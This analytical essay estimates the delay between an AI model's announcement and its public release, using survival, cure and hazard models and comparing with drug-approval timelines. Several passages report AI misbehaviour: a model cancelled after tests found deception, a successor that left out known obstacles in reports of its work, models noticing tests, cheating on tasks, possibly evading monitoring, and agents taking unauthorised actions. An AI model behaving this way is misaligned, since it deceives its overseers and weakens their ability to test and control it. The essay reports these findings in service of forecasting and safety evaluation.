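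These figures are illustrative, as is the curve they extend. The choice between "scrapped" and "delayed" makes no difference at day 90 but a 10-point difference at day 539. The cancellation date does not matter here because no model had been censored before day 50. Counting GPT-6.2 Astra as the release has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

Censoring the cancelled model on day 0 would give the same results as leaving it out, because a model with no waiting time adds nothing to a Kaplan-Meier curve. This is the most extreme form of the error in the invented example.

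The same-day date also limits what a forecaster can learn from the case. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before presenting it to the public, who learned of it mainly because the Journal reported the decision. Developers may drop many models at that stage without outsiders noticing. The first row is more relevant to a model that its developer has announced and still intends to sell. GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to forecasts made before an announcement, such as whether a rumoured model will appear by the end of the next month.

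### Whether a successor counts as a release

GPT-6.2 Astra would count as the release of GPT-6.1 Astra under terms like Polymarket's for GPT-5.6, which accept a later version. If the lag is measured by model instead, the answer depends on whether the two came from the same training run. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Journal's article, mentions that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for research. If GPT-6.2 Astra was built on that base, it could arguably be considered a repaired version of the cancelled model. But whether it was built on that base is unclear, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence for counting the two as one model when OpenAI names and numbers them separately.

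A successor's release does not prove that the developer solved the problem that stopped its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault resembles one of the two that OpenAI had given as reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have weighed it differently.

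Treating the cancelled model and GPT-6.2 Astra as separate models gives Astra an announcement lag of zero, because OpenAI announced and released it on the same day. The two then enter different parts of the two-part statistical model. Merging them gives one delayed model with a lag of 50 days. The choice therefore affects both the estimated share of same-day releases and the curve for delayed ones.

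A dataset can also miss a cancellation when two models share a version number. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from a different line. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, described it as the first of the 6.1 series to reach the public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. A dataset with one row for "GPT-6.1" would show a one-day lag and no cancellation.

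Mythos Preview raises the same choice, but the evidence is better because Anthropic describes its successor, released to the public as Fable 5, as a new model. Excluding GPT-6.1 Astra, the estimated chance that a delayed model is released by day 180 is 60% if Mythos Preview is censored, 56% if its replacement is treated as a competing event, and 67% if Fable 5 counts as its release.

The 67% figure measures the wait for a capability, which may matter more than a product name to a company planning its cyber defences. However, Fable 5 gives the public only part of Mythos Preview's cyber capability. The 56% figure is the right one for the lag of the model itself.

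### Llama 4 Behemoth and other models that never appeared

Some developers stop mentioning a model after announcing it. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters, on 5 April 2025, along with two smaller models that it released immediately. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta published test results for it and used it to help train one of the smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick.

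Llama 3.1 405B came out 96 days after Meta published early results for it, which gave forecasters some reason to expect that Meta would release Llama 4 Behemoth too. But in May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was postponing Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, The New York Times reported that senior staff in Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning it for a different model. Meta appears neither to have released Behemoth nor to have formally cancelled it. By 5 December 2026, 609 days had passed since Meta announced it, a longer wait than GPT-3's.

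Of the eleven delayed or abandoned models, eight were released. The other three are Behemoth, GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview.

| Coding of the other three | Released by day 90 | Released by day 180 | Released by day 539 | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored | 27% | 52% | 88% | 175 days |
| Cancelled or replaced | 27% | 45% | 73% | 264 days |

In the first row, Mythos Preview leaves the data on 9 June, as before, and the other two models leave on 5 December. In the second row, every model has a known outcome, so the cumulative incidence is the fraction of models released, which was five of eleven by day 180 and eight of eleven by day 539. This fraction does not depend on when Meta gave up on Behemoth, a date nobody outside the company knows.

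The 73% figure depends on which unreleased models the list includes. In June 2024 Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but no model of that name appeared. By the rule applied to GPT-5, this was not an announcement, because Anthropic had named a planned product without presenting a finished model or its results. Gopher, a DeepMind research language model with 280 billion parameters, does meet the definition of an announced model. DeepMind published its results in December 2021 but never opened the model to the public. Including Gopher would reduce the released share to eight in twelve, or 67%.

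Many laboratories have published models they never planned to sell, and a list that included them all would make release look rare. A forecaster asking about a future product could include only models that developers said they meant to release. That would exclude Gopher, but also Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented without planning to sell it to everyone. The exclusion has to depend on what the developer said when it announced the model, because excluding models on the grounds that they never came out would recreate the bias analysts were trying to remove.

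### A share of models that is never released

Estimating cumulative incidence requires a date, or at least an outcome, for each cancellation. When a developer says nothing, an outsider sees only a long wait and has to judge whether it will ever end. Cure models are designed for this situation. The name comes from medical research, where some patients never relapse after treatment and doctors cannot tell at first which ones. AI models that are never released correspond to the cured patients.

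Let π be the share of models that will never come out, and Sᵤ(t) the survival function of the rest. Then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t)

The curve levels off at π. For a model that has already waited t days, the probability that it will never come out is

π / [π + (1 − π) × Sᵤ(t)]

This probability rises with time because models destined for release gradually leave the waiting group, so those that will never be released make up a growing share of it. The same sorting of fast and slow models can make an average hazard fall, but here the slow group's hazard is zero. The table assumes that models destined for release have a constant hazard and an average wait of 187 days, the average of the eight completed lags.

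| Days already waited | Chance of never being released if π = 10% | Chance of never being released if π = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 180 | 23% | 40% |
| 365 | 44% | 64% |
| 609 | 74% | 87% |

By this illustrative calculation, the time Behemoth has gone without a release would be enough, even without the press reports, to make it more likely than not that Meta will never release it. Under the plain exponential curve, a forecaster would have kept giving it a 38% chance of release in the next 90 days, however long ago Meta had announced it.

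π is hard to estimate because a researcher can tell that the curve has levelled off only by following models for longer than almost any genuine delay. GPT-3 took 539 days, so by December 2026 only models announced before mid-June 2025 had been followed that long. The delayed cases above include seven such models, of which only Behemoth never came out. That is 14%, but the 95% interval runs from below 1% to 58%.

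The shape chosen for Sᵤ also affects the answer. Even with no cured share, the log-normal curve fitted to the delayed models leaves 6% of them unreleased after two years. A few models delayed for a very long time produce almost the same data as a few abandoned for good. Information about a particular model, such as its developer launching a replacement or moving the team to other work, will usually distinguish the two cases better than the shape of the curve does.

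### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Cumulative incidence and cure models both treat release as final, although a model can be withdrawn after release. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available to the public for about three days before the company suspended it. Around 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the order barred foreign nationals anywhere from using the models. This would have included some of Anthropic's staff, and the company suspended access for everyone.

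The government worried that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

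| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to about 12 June | General release | Limited access |
| About 12 June to late June | Suspended | Suspended |
| Late June to 30 June | Suspended | Limited access for over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | General release, with reduced usage limits until 7 July | Limited access |

Fable 5's announcement lag is still zero, but this does not count the roughly 19 days when the public could not use the model. A multi-state model can represent those days by assigning each AI model to one state at a time, such as announced, in limited access, generally released, suspended or cancelled, and giving each possible move between states its own hazard. Cumulative incidence is the special case in which an AI model starts in one state and can make only one move, to release or cancellation.

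A model can be withdrawn after release, so the share of models released by a given date can exceed the share available on that date. Ten days after announcement, ten of the 19 flagships in the earlier tables (53%) had been released, but only nine (47%) were available because Fable 5 was suspended on its tenth day. A business that wants to know whether it can rely on a model on a given date needs the share available, whereas the share released applies to contracts that pay out on release by that date.

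If a model is available for an average of A days between suspensions and each suspension lasts an average of B days, the public can use it for A/(A + B) of the time in the long run. For instance, a model suspended for 19 days after every 500 days of availability would be usable 96% of the time. The 500-day figure is invented, and a single suspension is too little evidence for a real estimate.

The simplest multi-state models assume the Markov property, which means that the next move depends only on the current state. This assumption fits Fable 5 poorly because the chance of restoration on a given day depended on how far talks with the government had progressed, and the return of Mythos 5 to selected organisations was a sign that the controls were easing. A better model would let the hazard of restoration change with the time since suspension and with access to related models.

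The possible transitions also depend on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 because it ran the model on servers it controlled. In 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weight model in years for a second time, and Samaa TV quoted Altman as explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". People who have downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them, whatever the developer or a government later decides. In a multi-state model of open-weight releases, the hazard of moving from general release back to suspension is therefore effectively zero.

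## What lengthens and shortens the lag

Governments can delay a model's first release as well as order a model off the market, as one did with Fable 5. Safety testing, a shortage of computing capacity, unfinished product work and regional law can also delay release. Competition mostly shortens the lag. Each of these causes acts by changing the hazard of release, with a lower hazard meaning a longer lag.

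### Safety testing

Outside evaluators often get only about a week with a model before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of that model for seven days. The biosecurity group SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days. Anthropic reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days, but it had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The dates for GPT-5 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked.

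| Model | Evaluator | Testing or access period | Working days | Days from first access to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | About 5 | Not published |
| GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | About 15 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November 2025 | 6 to 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 1 week | About 5 | Not published |
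| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 | 21 |

The EU Code of Practice, which miclchen quotes, recommends at least 20 business days of testing for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the testing periods in the table was that long. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came closest. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that evaluators had much more access than usual. Developers often don't publish how long evaluators had, so others may have had longer with these models.

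Such short periods suggest that the launch date limits testing more often than testing delays the launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misalignment, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. The model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that it would need substantial further experiments to get useful evidence. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software for evaluating it, a practice that could let a misaligned model interfere with its own tests. The company saw no significant risk of this with Opus 4.6.

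A 20-day minimum would have given the UK institute 17 more working days with Opus 4.6. That could have delayed the launch by more than three weeks, or not at all if testing had begun earlier in development. But when testing starts earlier, the model tested may differ from the one released. The final version of Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot the institute tested, and more often mentioned that it might be in a test.

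Testing before the announcement lengthens the internal lag but not the announcement lag. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before launch, yet GPT-5's announcement lag was zero. Even for o3, which had a 117-day announcement lag, METR's evaluation took only about three weeks.

Test results usually affect the lag more than the length of testing does. Tests that find nothing alarming barely affect the release date, whereas bad results led OpenAI to hold GPT-6 Astra back for four weeks and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. An average effect of testing would therefore be inaccurate for most models.

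More computing power can shorten some testing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. That would take about 29 days on 1,000 A100s and three days on 10,000. Human testing is harder to speed up. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning GPT-5.5 by hand.

Longer testing may not settle some questions. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also wanted to know whether future models might simply be getting better at evading their developer's monitoring. It thinks answering this would require deep access to internal systems, which ordinary pre-release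 testing doesn't provide.

Developers can also exclude an evaluator from pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents, mostly running on Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, but it is unclear whether this explains its decision on Mythos 5.1.

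### Competition

In his post with Anders, Buck Shlegeris argues that rivalry shortens lags. OpenAI could wait about seven months between finishing GPT-4's pretraining and releasing the model because it was well ahead of its rivals. Its lead has since shrunk, and Shlegeris thinks it probably can't hold back a leading model for that long again.

Shlegeris expects the internal lag and the internal-public gap to both grow if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its own research. That company could keep its best model for internal use without losing many customers.

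Some events of 2026 fit this argument. In April, Anthropic withheld a model with unusual cyber abilities from the public. It released Fable 5 on 9 June, just as its lead was shrinking. By 26 June, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in the same week that, according to Axios, Meta and SpaceXAI released updated models.

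Other events fit less well with the idea that competition shortens the lag. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for 28 days while Fable 5 was on sale, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra despite the same competition. Competition may shorten waits that are mainly commercial but not override a serious safety concern.

Mythos Preview is also weak evidence that a lead lengthens the lag, because Anthropic said it withheld the model for being dangerous. The most advanced model is often the first with a new dangerous ability, so commercial leads and safety concerns tend to occur together. Stronger evidence would be a company withholding a leading model that posed no special danger.

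Competition could lengthen the announcement lag. A company worried about losing customers might show its next model months early to persuade them to wait. Its lag would then grow even if competition also sped up development and testing.

### Computing capacity and product readiness

A chip shortage usually restricts who can use a model more than it delays general release. OpenAI cited limited capacity when it rolled out Astra gradually, but anyone could get access by paying for an eligible plan. The company also planned a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips for July 2026, and limited it to selected customers while it added capacity. Developers can also ration a model with higher prices and usage limits. A shortage therefore lowers the hazard of a cheap or free release much more than that of a first paid release.

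Unfinished product work lowers the hazard early in the wait, and the hazard should rise as developers fix the remaining problems. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards might block legitimate requests during the preview, and used customers' feedback to reduce these errors before general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on that model before release. The wait can be much longer if the product needs a cheaper or faster version of the model, as happened with Sora and o3.

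### Government review of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a government delaying a release. The US government asked OpenAI to restrict the model before launch, the first time it had asked this of an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, and Altman met White House staff in early June. On 24 June, Altman discussed it with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

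Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 Sol first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Based on its own tests, OpenAI rated the model below the Critical level of cyber risk because the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. Altman told employees that OpenAI hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks after the limited launch.

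The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies. OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release, but Axios reported that it had not expected to need government approval for each customer. OpenAI complied but publicly objected to this becoming the normal process, saying it kept the model from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, then did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop*, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July,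 and Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration.

The request probably added at most 13 days to the announcement lag, and the full 13 only if OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone on 26 June. Even without the request, OpenAI might have chosen a shorter preview, since it gave its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release. The effect on the internal lag is harder to judge because the government's involvement began weeks before the announcement.

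The hazard of general release was close to zero during the review and rose sharply once officials were satisfied. A forecaster on 6 July would therefore have learned more from news of the testing than from the number of days already waited. The review had no published deadline, unlike drug reviews, where regulators work to target dates.

### Regional law

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, is the largest study of how law affects release dates. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. For each release, GovAI compared availability in the EU and UK with availability in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely cause of any difference.

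One study found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. It counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, including computing capacity, language support and product readiness.

Data protection law appears to have been the main legal obstacle, especially where it concerned training on personal data. Companies faced greater barriers with images, audio and live video than with text. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused delays, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable.

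The EU's rate was higher than the UK's, although their data protection laws are similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. The lag can therefore depend on how regulators apply a law, as well as on what the law requires.

The number of delays is more certain than whether regulation caused them, because companies often supply the public explanation and may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that a product was unfinished. Delays also varied by company. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, more than any other company in the study.

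In the GovAI study, 89% of releases reached the EU without a delay. Delays became less common over time, and the study found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. News coverage can make regional delays seem more common than they are. Fortune (2025), for example, listed Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and several other products as delayed in Europe, and Sora as still unavailable there.

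A recorded delay can affect only some users. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days after its US release, but European developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the first day. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, urging policymakers to weigh such delays when designing AI rules.

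These European delays do not affect the lags in the earlier tables, which end with release in the developer's home market. A statistical model of European release dates would measure a second lag from the day of the US release and allow regional law to lower the hazard of European release. This would separate the effect of European law from that of safety testing before the US launch.

### How causes enter a proportional-hazards model

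The standard way to estimate several causes at once is a proportional-hazards model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard when every x is zero. Each x records one cause. For example, x might be 1 if the government is reviewing the model and 0 if it isn't. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the number by which that cause multiplies the hazard. An x can change during the wait, for example when a review ends.

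A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that a model with that cause is half as likely to be released on any given day as one without it that has waited equally long. It does not necessarily double the average wait. If S₀(t) is the share of models without the cause that are still unreleased at day t, and θ is the hazard ratio, then the share with the cause is S₀(t) raised to the power θ. In the Kaplan-Meier curve for delayed models, 67% are still unreleased at day 90. A hazard ratio of 0.5 would raise that share to 0.67 to the power 0.5, or 82%.

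The nine delayed models show how such a ratio is estimated and how little they can reveal about it. Let x be 1 for the three announced in 2026 (GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos Preview) and 0 for the other six. On each release day, Cox's method compares the released model with all those still waiting. On day 13, three models from 2026 and six older ones were waiting, and GPT-5.6 came out. The probability that the released model would be GPT-5.6 was θ/(3θ + 6). Multiplying this by the probabilities for Astra and Gemini Ultra gives

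L(θ) = θ/(3θ + 6) × θ/(2θ + 6) × 1/(θ + 6)

The later releases add no information about θ, because Mythos Preview leaves the data before them and no other model from 2026 is still waiting. L is highest when θ is about 6.8, which would mean that a waiting model from 2026 was nearly seven times as likely to be released on a given day as an older one. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 80, so the true effect could be a slowdown or a very large speedup. If Mythos Preview stays in the data until 5 December, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.5, depending on which day in March its wait began.

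The year of announcement is also a proxy for several causes. By 2026, competition was stronger, developers had established products to sell, and the government was reviewing models. A single ratio for 2026 cannot separate the effects of these changes.

Testing government review alone produces an absurd result. Suppose x is 1 only for GPT-5.6, the only delayed model whose stated reason for waiting was a formal government request. It had the shortest lag of the nine, so the best-fitting hazard ratio is infinite, as if a government request guaranteed immediate release. The error comes from comparing GPT-5.6 only with other delayed models. Without the request, OpenAI might have released it on the day of announcement. Government review may therefore lower p, the probability of same-day release in the two-part model, by turning same-day releases into short delays. An analyst should let each cause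 affect both p and the hazard among delayed models.

More cases would help, but a few dozen releases would still support only one or two variables. For a cause present in a share q of cases, the standard error of log θ is roughly

1/√[D × q × (1 − q)]

where D is the number of releases observed. With 30 releases, half of them subject to the cause, the standard error is 0.37. A measured hazard ratio of 2 would then have a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 4.1, barely enough to show any effect.

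Adding variables widens the interval when causes occur together. If the other variables explain three-quarters of the variation in government review, the standard error of its estimated effect doubles and the interval grows to between 0.5 and 8. A common rule of thumb, ten releases per variable, would allow three variables with 30 releases, but one or two is more realistic because these causes overlap.

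A Bayesian analyst can include more causes by specifying in advance how large each effect is likely to be. For example, a prior might give a 95% chance that the hazard ratio for 2026 lies between about 0.4 and 2.7, centred on 1. Combining that prior with the estimate of 6.8 gives about 1.3, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.2. The prior has about 86% of the weight, so the result mostly reflects the analyst's judgement, and any report of it should state the prior.

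### Release as a threshold

A hazard ratio describes how much a cause changes the chance of release but not how the developer reaches its decision. A threshold model is closer to the decision itself. The developer gathers evidence that a model is ready, through tests, fixes and customer trials, and releases it once the evidence meets a bar. Let readiness after t days be

X(t) = μt + σW(t)

Here μ is the drift, the average daily gain in readiness, and σ sets the size of random setbacks and advances. W(t) is Brownian motion, a standard model of accumulated random movement. Release happens when X(t) first reaches the bar, a.

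The resulting lags follow an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean a/μ, the bar divided by the drift, and variance aσ²/μ³. The hazard starts near zero because a new model has little evidence behind it. It rises as more models approach the bar, then falls because most of those still unreleased have had setbacks and remain far below it.

In an example with invented numbers, readiness starts at 0, the bar is 100 points and the drift is one point per day, with σ = 10. The average lag is 100 days and the median is 68. If the developer raises the bar to 150 points before the wait begins, the average rises to 150 days and the median to 113.

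| Days already waited | Still unreleased, bar at 100 | Released in the next 30 days, bar at 100 | Still unreleased, bar at 150 | Released in the next 30 days, bar at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 17% | 100% | 2% |
| 30 | 83% | 34% | 98% | 17% |
| 90 | 38% | 30% | 62% | 24% |
| 180 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 23% |
| 360 | 3% | 21% | 6% | 20% |

The stricter safety standard greatly reduces the chance of release in the first 30 days (hazard ratio about 0.14) but makes little difference to a model that has already waited six months (about 0.90 between days 180 and 210). A proportional-hazards model assumes a constant ratio, so it would understate the standard's early effect and overstate its late effect.

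Raising the bar later in the wait increases the remaining time by a larger proportion. A model at 80 points needs 20 more days on average to reach a bar of 100. Raising the bar by half, to 150, makes the expected remaining wait 70 days, three and a half times as long. The White House request for GPT-5.6 came late, one or two days before the launch. OpenAI's extra wait was short, which would fit a small increase in the bar or very fast work to meet it.

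More testers or computing power would also increase the drift, and a shortage of either would reduce it. Competition might increase the drift by making a company work faster, or lower the bar by making it accept more risk. Either would shorten the lag, but only a lower bar would mean releasing the model with less evidence that it was safe.

In principle, the spread of lags could help distinguish a higher bar from slower progress. The average lag is 150 days whether the developer raises the bar to 150 or the drift falls to two-thirds of a point per day with the bar still at 100. But the standard deviation would be 122 days with the higher bar and 184 days with the slower drift. Nine delayed models are far too few to detect that difference.

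Drift can be negative if each round of training or testing reveals more problems than the developer fixes. The probability of reaching the bar is then exp(−2a|μ|/σ²). With the bar at 100, σ at 10 and a loss of half a point per day, 37% of models would still reach the bar by chance, and the other 63% would never be released. Negative drift is one explanation for the share of unreleased models in a cure model, and it may describe GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI judged worse than its predecessor in two respects.

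## Base rates from drug approvals and software launches

Nine delayed models are too few to show how long a typical delay lasts, so forecasters can also look at waits for other products. A set of past cases used this way is called a reference class, and the typical wait or outcome within it is the base rate. Two reference classes have usable records: new drugs, because regulators date each step, and commercial software, because companies have announced it early for decades.

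A reference class is useful if it resembles AI releases in four ways. The wait starts when a company shows that a specific product exists, and ends when anyone can buy it. The company waits for similar reasons. It is also as free to cancel as an AI developer is, because a class with few cancellations would make release seem more certain than it is. The table gives each class up to two points per feature, and these scores are illustrative judgements.

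| Class | Start event | End event | Reason for waiting | Freedom to cancel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug review | 1: a finished product goes to outside assessors | 1: permission to sell, but not the sale itself | 1: safety, judged mainly from completed trials | 1: the company can withdraw, but the regulator can also refuse | 4 |
| Drug launch in further countries | 0: the drug is already on sale elsewhere | 2: the drug goes on sale | 0: mostly price | 2: the company can skip a country | 4 |
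| Software announced before launch | 2: a public announcement | 2: the product goes on sale | 1: unfinished work and marketing, seldom safety | 2: the company decides alone | 7 |

Software launches are the closest match to AI releases overall, but they are a poor match on safety, the reason developers gave for most of the AI delays. Drug review is a better match on safety, though a worse one in the other respects.

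### The US drug review clock

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must complete clinical trials and then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. Under the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and the FDA accepts target times for its decisions. The targets are six months for priority drugs, which could significantly improve treatment, and ten months for most others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the FDA commits to meeting these targets for 90% of new drugs, though no law requires it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

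For drugs with a new active ingredient, the review clock now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets amount to about 8 and 12 months from submission. The targets are for a decision, which may be a refusal. A company that fixes the problems and reapplies starts a new clock, so the total wait for approval can be much longer than the target.

Most new drugs now qualify for faster FDA review. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that 34 of the 50 new drugs in 2021 (68%) had priority review, compared with an average of 55%. If the FDA had decided on all 50 exactly on their target dates, the average wait would have been a little over nine months. In *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, more than half of the products had at least one special designation or faster pathway.

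Reviews of new uses for existing drugs are quicker. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* found a median review time of six months for 146 new uses that the FDA approved between 2017 and 2019. These cases are a closer match for an established developer's new model than an unknown company's first drug would be. But the sample includes only successful applications, so it can't be used to estimate how often the FDA refuses such applications.

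The shortest of these reviews were in a programme for cancer drugs in which the FDA starts examining trial data before the full application arrives. They took about half as long as other priority cancer reviews, partly because the FDA did some of the work before the measured review period began. AI developers can similarly test a model before announcing it.

These figures predate April 2025, when the FDA cut about 3,500 staff positions. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a paper on drugs that damage the heart, warned that the cut could lengthen reviews. A base rate from 2017 to 2019 may therefore understate current waits.

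### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether the targets had affected drug safety. According to *Harvard Magazine*, the data covered every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They examined how the timing of approvals changed after the 1992 law, then compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

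Approvals became concentrated in the weeks just before the deadlines, and the drugs from those two months had more problems later:

| Later event | Odds ratio, compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker discontinues at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

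An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If companies withdrew 2% of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The confidence intervals are wide because withdrawals are rare, so the study is better evidence that a difference exists than of its size.

Nardinelli and colleagues at the FDA disputed the study in a 2008 response. In any such study, the deadline may not be the cause of the later problems. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, but a drug with ambiguous trial results is more likely to occupy them until the last weeks, and it might cause more problems later even if they had unlimited time.

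Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with a longer sample and more measures of safety, including safety alerts and major label changes. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. In a supplementary analysis, they matched drugs with similar characteristics. This addresses part of the objection, but matching cannot correct for reviewers' doubts that were not recorded in the data.

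Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees indicates that deadlines may cause harm by cutting short the last stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plans for managing risk. A missed deadline is visible at once and can cost the agency money, whereas the harm from a poor decision appears slowly and may never be noticed. Officials under pressure therefore have a reason to meet the deadline even if the quality of the review suffers.

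Faster review can still be worthwhile. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research in which priority drugs were twice as likely as standard ones to need label revisions after approval. But it also cites a median health gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) per patient for priority uses, compared with 0.007 for standard ones. Patients would have lost much of that gain while waiting for a slower review.

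### Approval as a decision to stop learning

Deadlines matter because a reviewer can nearly always learn more by waiting. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models drug approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which the regulator has to decide when to stop gathering evidence and act. The agency watches the harm that a drug causes in trials, which follows

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger, which the agency doesn't know; σ is the amount of noise in the evidence; and z(t) is Brownian motion. The threshold model of AI releases uses the same mathematics, but in that model the developer waits for readiness to reach a fixed level. Carpenter's agency is estimating μ, and further evidence becomes less valuable as its estimate improves.

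Approval is hard to reverse, partly because withdrawing a dangerous drug damages the agency's reputation. The agency therefore waits to approve a drug until the expected benefit exceeds both the expected harm and the value of further information.

Suppose a product is worth 10 units if it is safe and does 30 units of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. Another month of testing would subtract 1 unit but show whether the product is dangerous, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7. The seller should wait, even though immediate release would do more good than harm on average. Testing stops being worthwhile once the chance of danger falls below 1 in 30.

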